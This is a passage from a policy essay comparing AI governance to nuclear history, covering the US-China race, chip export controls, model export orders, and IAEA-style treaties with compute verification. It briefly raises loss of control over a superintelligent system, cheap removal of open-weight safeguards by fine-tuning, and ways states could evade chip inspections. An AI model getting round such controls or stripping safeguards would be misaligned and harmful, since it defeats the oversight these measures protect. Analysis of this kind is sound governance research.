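Tooze also objects that the existential risks now discussed in Silicon Valley became part of the nuclear race only in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb. That seems right, apart from the brief scare about igniting the atmosphere. Someone who fears extinction from AI would learn more from the arms race of the 1950s than from Los Alamos.

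### The argument for racing

Advocates of racing argue that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rivals will try to build it whatever the United States does, so the United States should get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei has urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Kluth writes that neither government wants to slow down because each has to assume that the other might cheat. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

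The Second World War gives this argument some support. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the war would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less sure how much a country lost by getting the bomb second once the war was over. The Soviet Union got it four years after the United States and still became a superpower, because even a later bomb can deter an attack.

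Supporters of a race therefore have to prove that a lead of a few months or years would become permanent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for this to happen, AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also defeat their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI improves gradually, other countries can build their own systems and stay roughly level.

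One can also want the United States to win the AI race without wanting a crash programme. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the real lessons of the wartime effort are the importance of talent and steady research funding, and warns that China is applying them while the United States risks forgetting them.

### The Manhattan trap

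Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these same assumptions imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

If China's leaders believed that an American project would leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. They might not do so if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the model's weights, and an attack becomes more tempting if it can't.

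A race that avoided war could still end in loss of control over the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. If AI improved suddenly enough to make a lead decisive, researchers would have very little time to work out how to control it. And if they did control it, the few people in charge would hold enormous power over their own country, which weakens the argument for racing to protect democracy.

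These dangers change what kind of game the two governments are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

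Suppose a government believes its rival will hold back with probability $q$. Holding back is then worth $10q$ on average, and racing is worth $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$. Holding back is better if

$$q > \tfrac{1}{9},$$

so even an 11 or 12 percent chance of the rival's restraint would be enough. But this depends heavily on the 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the government would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Much of the disagreement is about this one number. A government that expects to control superintelligence and avoid a war will put it high, and one that expects either to go wrong will put it low.

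Trust matters even to a government that recognises the danger. In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build. Reliable evidence that China wasn't building would remove their reason for taking the risk.

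Opponents of a race therefore have to show that such evidence can be obtained. Katzke and Futerman think it can, because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is the weakest step in their argument, because today's most capable models are commercial products, and companies train them on the same kinds of chips they use to serve ordinary customers.

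Rebecca Gibbons also resists the call for speed. In her September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, she uses the Manhattan Project framing, along with command and weapon safety, to argue that the US government needs space and time to address the threats from advanced AI. She recalls that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. His regret is a reason to check whether a rival is actually racing, but it doesn't show whether one is racing now. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* looks at what followed the American victory. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

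### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when it published a plan to do so by 2030. But Transformer gathers evidence that building AGI isn't its priority. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 only promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state-run project on the American model would require.

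The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would first have to act in the physical world.

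Public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and a cautious sentence in a five-year plan can lead to a large budget later. The article isn't a neutral source either, since its writer co-wrote a paper critical of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, which has also funded think tanks that helped shape American policy towards China. Still, centralised computing would be hard to hide, so its absence is meaningful. The evidence fits a government that wants a strong AI industry much better than it fits one running its own Manhattan Project.

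Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to Transformer's account of a New Yorker report. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

### What the framing changed

The clearest result of the call is the Genesis Mission, since the president invoked the Manhattan Project in the order that created it. But the comparison may have changed how the work is described more than the work itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the early money came from the department's regular budget, including money for efforts already under way. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research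 funds. The order has not led to an American programme to acquire AGI.

The broader idea of a race with China has had more influence, but it hasn't led to a single policy. Biden's officials told Axios that they had planned their moves to keep China from getting ahead, and they restricted the country's access to advanced chips. Trump's advisers cited the same race to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. His 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, calls for fewer regulatory barriers and more military purchases of AI.

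It's harder to show that the race story defeated particular laws. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. His adviser David Sacks cited a new Chinese model as proof that this was right, but only after Trump had made the decision.

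Critics also say the framing has damaged international cooperation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She recalls a Chinese participant at a meeting saying that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The claim is plausible, but it rests on one person's account, and by 2026 the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI anyway.

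## Treating AI chips like uranium

The United States has also tried to win its race with China by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and the best-known argument for doing so compares selling chips to selling nuclear weapons. In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to Chinese companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, in an interview at Davos, called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He then imagined the seller bragging that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

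Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the comparison "lunacy" in April and said that China already had computing power and chips of its own, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. At Stanford in May, he objected to any comparison between atomic bombs and Nvidia's GPUs, the type of processor that AI companies use. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own family.

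The billion users are weak evidence, because most of them have a single processor for games or office work, while a frontier model takes many thousands of far more powerful ones. Some people also own antique glassware that contains uranium, but that has no bearing on bomb-grade uranium. Huang's point about China's existing chips is stronger, because the danger of a sale depends on how much it adds to the buyer's capabilities.

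Amodei's comparison is also inexact because a warhead is ready to use, while the buyer of an H200 still has to train a model or obtain one. A closer precedent is the research reactor that Canada supplied to India in the 1950s. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, made plutonium in it, and in 1974 exploded a nuclear device containing that plutonium. Canada had supplied useful civilian equipment with no way to enforce the promise, and critics of the H200 sales have much the same worry.

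### What happened to the H200 sales

The United States first restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. President Trump changed direction in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200 to China.

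In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging each one separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also passed through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

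By the end of May the department had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, but few H200s arrived. On 14 July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Much of the obstruction came from the Chinese government. It let in limited deliveries in August while Chinese companies turned to domestic chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for China's permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

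Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

A government that wanted a bomb would hardly turn down enriched uranium. Beijing's behaviour looks more like industrial policy, though a government that considered AI vital to its security might also refuse to depend on a rival's chips. Either way, the episode weakens Huang's case for selling. He argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market, but Beijing was protecting that market even when Washington was willing to sell.

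Huang had left Nvidia on 12 November, in a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American officials are investigating for smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later. On 3 December he told senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he still maintains that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

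### Why chips resemble fissile material

The most careful version of the comparison predates this dispute and appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues compared compute with uranium and explained why governments might find it easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are information that people can copy, while compute comes from physical chips, which sellers can withhold and regulators can count. A large collection of chips is hard to hide because it needs a building and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best chips.

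The supply chain for AI chips is still concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Few industries have so many points at which one government's refusal could stop production.

Chips are also easy to measure. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. American export rules use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

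$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP that the Commerce Department adopted in November 2026 therefore equals roughly 750 H200s. The uranium limit is based on how much a bomb needs, which physics determines, but there is no physical threshold above which a number of chips becomes dangerous.

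In one respect, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A bomb uses up its fissile material, but a chip that has trained one model can train another the next month. A government that allows chip exports therefore adds to the buyer's productive capacity for as long as the chips last.

### Where chips are harder to control

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and nuclear inspectors can find microscopic traces of them in dust wiped from a surface. Chips leave no such traces. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Huang had once dismissed the idea of smuggling by pointing out that one of Nvidia's most advanced systems weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. But Reuters explains that smugglers send servers through third countries and intermediary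 companies. In December Huang accepted under questioning that some chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Unlike uranium, a chip can report its location. Nvidia offers customers optional software that can indicate which country a chip is running in. The company has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. If these checks worked reliably, chips would in this respect be easier to track than fissile material.

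As with models, peaceful and military uses of chips are hard to separate, because a seller can't tell from an H200 whether the buyer will use it to recommend videos or to plan military operations. The companies that received American approval included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, large consumer businesses that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. A Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

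Uranium also stays useful far longer than AI chips do. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile from the 1950s still works in a bomb. Chips improve so quickly that the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Regulators therefore have to keep moving the performance limit. If they leave it where it is, it eventually covers ordinary equipment, but if they raise it with each generation, rivals can buy large numbers of chips that were state of the art two years earlier.

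### Renting instead of buying

Unlike uranium, a chip can be used over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can use one in Malaysia. After the United States tightened its rules on sales, several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy these chips could apparently still rent time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). American officials had said earlier that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

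The Institute for Progress had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. These estimates imply that renting, which is largely legal, would supply more than four times as much compute as the smuggling that received most of the attention.

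A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's operator also needs one if it starts serving those companies with chips it already has. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

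The Commerce Department exempted commercial recommender systems like those shops and social networks use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exemption is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what a customer is doing with rented chips. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed a new law.

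### A stolen bomb is one bomb

The technologies differ more in their outputs than in their inputs, chips and uranium. A thief who steals a bomb gets one bomb, and the owner no longer has it. Copying a model's weights gives the thief all of the model's capabilities, but the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can then make more copies and run them at the same time.

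Often nobody has to steal a model's weights, because companies publish them. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. They also wrote that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that the developer can do very little to stop this once the weights are public.

Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be much wider or narrower. But even a lag of a year or two would be very short compared with the decades over which nuclear weapons have spread.

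The contrast slightly overstates how much harder AI is to contain. The difficulty of enriching uranium is only part of the reason that just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many more could have built them and chose not to, often because an ally promised to protect them or because they had signed a treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Political choices could slow the spread of AI too, but they would have to influence companies and individuals as well as governments. A government can keep its own laboratories from building a bomb much more easily than it can keep its citizens from downloading an AI model.

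Chips still matter after a model has been copied, because the copies need chips to run. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight H200s. Those fit in a single server, which a criminal group could afford. Running thousands of copies, to search for software flaws around the clock or do the work of a large research laboratory, could take thousands of chips.

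Chip controls are far better at limiting how much AI someone can use than at limiting who can use it at all. They offer little protection against a person who needs a few hours of dangerous advice from a downloaded model. They are more useful against a state that wants a huge automated workforce, which is probably the strongest reason to keep them now that capable models are free to download.

### Export controls on the models themselves

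In June 2026 the American government tried to control AI models directly. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government cited national security but didn't publish the order.

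Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure it was complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It withdrew the order on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The nearest nuclear counterpart is the control of information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts the details of nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone works them out. But this inconveniences almost nobody, because very few people have a legitimate use for a bomb design. The order to Anthropic cut off a commercial product.

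The episode shows that a government can control a closed model in a way it can't control uranium it has already exported. Because Anthropic hadn't published the weights, one letter to the company was enough to remove the models from use worldwide. A similar letter to the publisher of an open-weight model would achieve very little, since users would already have their copies. The government's control over Fable 5 also matters only until open-weight models can do the same things, because turning off Fable 5 would then no longer keep the capability from anyone.

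### Denial and delay

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make the fullest case against the uranium comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They first argue that AI has a much wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. Kahn and Horowitz would rather leave AI to bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the agencies that oversee medicines and civil aviation.

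Controls on AI interfere with a lot of harmless activity, but that doesn't mean they fail. A government could accept the interference if it thought the danger was large enough.

Their objection about inputs is more damaging. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such input. Smugglers move chips, Chinese companies will eventually learn to make good ones, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. The events of 2026 support them on smuggling and on China's determination to use its own chips. But the nuclear cartel didn't have complete control either. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan later enriched its own uranium. Export controls didn't stop Pakistan from getting the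 bomb, but they made getting it slower and harder.

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing effect, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like the combustion engine, because a country's advantage depends on how good its version is. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their argument is a good reply to Amodei's comparison with a warhead sale, since each additional shipment of H200s makes China somewhat stronger without any single one putting it over a threshold.

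If the value of AI depends on staying ahead, that also helps the case for export controls. A country whose first bomb is delayed by two years still gets the full benefit when it has one, whereas a rival that is always two years behind in AI is always at a disadvantage. Kahn and Horowitz themselves accept that export controls buy time, and say the policy question is what to do with it.

The size of that window can be estimated roughly. Suppose China's compute doubles every $D$ months and new rules remove a share $s$ of it. China then reaches any given total later by

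$$T = D \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

months. Renting and smuggling together came to about 40 percent in the Institute for Progress's forecast. If the rules eliminated both and China's compute doubled every year, the delay would be about nine months. If Chinese companies made up half the loss with domestic chips, it would be about four. Enforcement won't be perfect, so these are closer to upper limits than to predictions.

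Export controls also encourage Chinese companies to develop substitutes, and China can retaliate by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. Whether a nine-month delay justifies these drawbacks depends on the danger. Nine months is a long time to repair software flaws found with a new model, before rivals and criminals have a model that can find them. The delay helps less against a danger with no known defence, unless someone finds one in that time.

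## An international agency and treaty on the nuclear model

Unlike export controls, which restrain only the buyer, a treaty could also restrain the seller. Most people who want such a treaty for AI have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed their models. Three weeks later Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he admired for its expertise and its limited regulatory powers, but that only the UN's member states could create one. That November, *An international treaty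 to implement a global compute cap* (2023) went further with a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, which borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested three international bodies for AI. In the first, scientists from many countries would collaborate to build the most advanced AI, as physicists collaborate at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The second, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The third, something like a technical United Nations, would supervise how people used the results. Digi24 reports that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would allow only countries with adequate domestic regulation to have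 powerful chips.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty article by article and cites a precedent for nearly every clause. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a version in conference proceedings in July 2026.

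These people all cite the IAEA, but most of them want an AI agency with more power than it has. The IAEA can't forbid a government to build a reactor or order it to close one. It mainly checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. An agency that could hold back a model's release, as OpenAI's leaders suggested, would have more power over AI companies than the IAEA has over nuclear power stations.

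### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for international nuclear control was more radical than the IAEA. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors couldn't police a world in which every country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, because the same plants could supply either power stations or bombs. The committee wanted an international authority to own the mines and plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

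Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that violators should face swift punishment and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted governments to ban and destroy all bombs first, settle inspection later, and keep the veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, so the abstention effectively ended it.

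Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and probably no terms would have satisfied him. But Baruch's terms would have been hard for any rival to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. The Americans tested two more at Bikini Atoll during the talks.

The order of steps would also be a problem for an AI treaty. If every country stopped training on the same day, the leader would still have the best models unless the treaty also required it to delete them. A rival might accept that if it feared superintelligence more than being second, but Stalin did not fear the bomb more than being second.

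### The NPT bargain

Governments settled for something more modest. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries could have nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the NPT came into force in 1970.

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise not to help anyone else get them. The others promise not to build any and accept IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty protects their right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice. The treaty has 191 parties, according to Scher and colleagues.

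The bargain depends on being able to share the peaceful technology while withholding the dangerous part. As the comparison of power reactors with general-purpose models showed, this is much harder for AI. A country could still use models that run on someone else's computers, but the provider could cut off its access. That is a less generous offer than a reactor of its own, and governments that worry about dependence on the United States or China might not promise to give up advanced AI in return.

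The NPT's division of countries into two classes is also a problem. India never signed the treaty because it considered the division discriminatory. The United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), so it makes sense to give them the leading roles in an AI treaty, but other countries would then have the same reason to object as India did.

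### How IAEA inspection works

Nuclear inspection starts with bookkeeping. A government declares how much nuclear material each plant holds, and the plant's operator records everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors measure samples and compare them with the records. The quantity they calculate is called material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

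If every measurement were perfect and nobody stole anything, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material would be zero. But measurement errors matter in a big plant. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1 percent measurement error can't account for 80 kilograms by bookkeeping alone.

The IAEA judges whether a discrepancy is serious by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the error in that large plant is enough plutonium for ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material. Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

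Inspectors' deadlines reflect how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. The deadline is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a state would first have to extract, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

If inspectors find something they can't resolve, the Director General reports to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board decides that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. These are also the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

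### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at the same complex they had been visiting. Their rules had allowed them to check only the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material as well in countries that sign it. The agency did better when it returned to Iraq. In March 2003 its head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. The United States invaded despite this report and found no such programme either.

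North Korea opened its sites to inspection in 1992 and declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, partly because of American satellite images, and North Korea refused. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments failed to stop the violation even though the inspectors had caught it early.

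The IAEA learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz after an exile group revealed it in 2002. In 2006 the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for lifting most of the sanctions, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

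Nuclear inspectors have been much better at checking sites they know about than at finding secret ones. Governments' spies, satellites and informants have often supplied the first clue of a secret site, and an AI agency would probably depend on them at least as much.

### Counting chips and checking what they did

An AI inspector would begin with a register of chips rather than a stock of plutonium. The size of a training run depends on the number of chips $N$, the operations each can perform per second $s$, the share of that speed they achieve in practice $u$, and the time $t$:

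$$C = N \times s \times u \times t.$$

A developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to perform $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, assuming each chip achieves 40 percent of its top speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

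Knowing where the chips are doesn't show how developers are using them. In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker compared AI verification with the record of nuclear arms control and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments had already managed. He reasoned that inspectors with access to the chips could check how developers had used them, but he thought engineers would first need methods that were secure, affordable and able to protect secrets. He also wanted governments to build an incomplete system early, so that they could fill its gaps quickly if they later decided to sign a treaty.

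The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one such check in the same year. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Nobody would have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction $f$ of the chips did undeclared work and inspectors picked $n$ chips at random, their chance of picking at least one of the guilty ones would be

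$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a tenth of a data centre's chips were involved in a violation, checking 29 at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the centre had a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Plutonium accounting lacks this advantage, because its absolute error grows with the size of the plant. But sampling works only for registered chips, and a state could keep some off the register, just as Iraq hid its secret nuclear programme from inspectors.

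Governments may find it easier to agree on a rule if they can verify compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites Baker on this point. It describes ten ways to detect violations, with a precedent for each and an example of how a government could evade it.

Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips have security features strong enough to resist a determined owner, and estimate that good ones would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, and military data centres would be especially hard to inspect. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference (running a finished model) does, so inspectors could allow only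 slow connections between chips. A data centre could then serve customers but not train a large model. Slow connections won't be enough, though, if the finished model can do dangerous AI research by itself.

Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear comparison leads people to overestimate how well countries could control the spread of models. Baker's argument is consistent with this objection because it concerns large-scale development, and inspecting a data centre doesn't recover a model that people have already downloaded.

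### A limit that keeps moving

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon. Some critics think this is far too high. In the 1990s, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a skilled designer needed much less and that the agency should lower the figure to 1 kilogram. But the amount a given design needs doesn't fall each year.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability does fall, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

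$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. Suppose a treaty limits training to $10^{26}$ operations, which was the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The table shows what the same capability would take three years later. It also shows how long the training would last on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored sites, using their optimistic assumptions about speed.

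| Improvement each year | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 34 years |
| Threefold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 years |
| Sixfold | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 11 months |
| 60-fold | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 8 hours |

At the threefold rate, a developer could stay below 4 percent of the legal limit and still get the capability that the treaty was supposed to prevent. At the sixfold rate, someone could do it in under a year with about $500,000 worth of chips.

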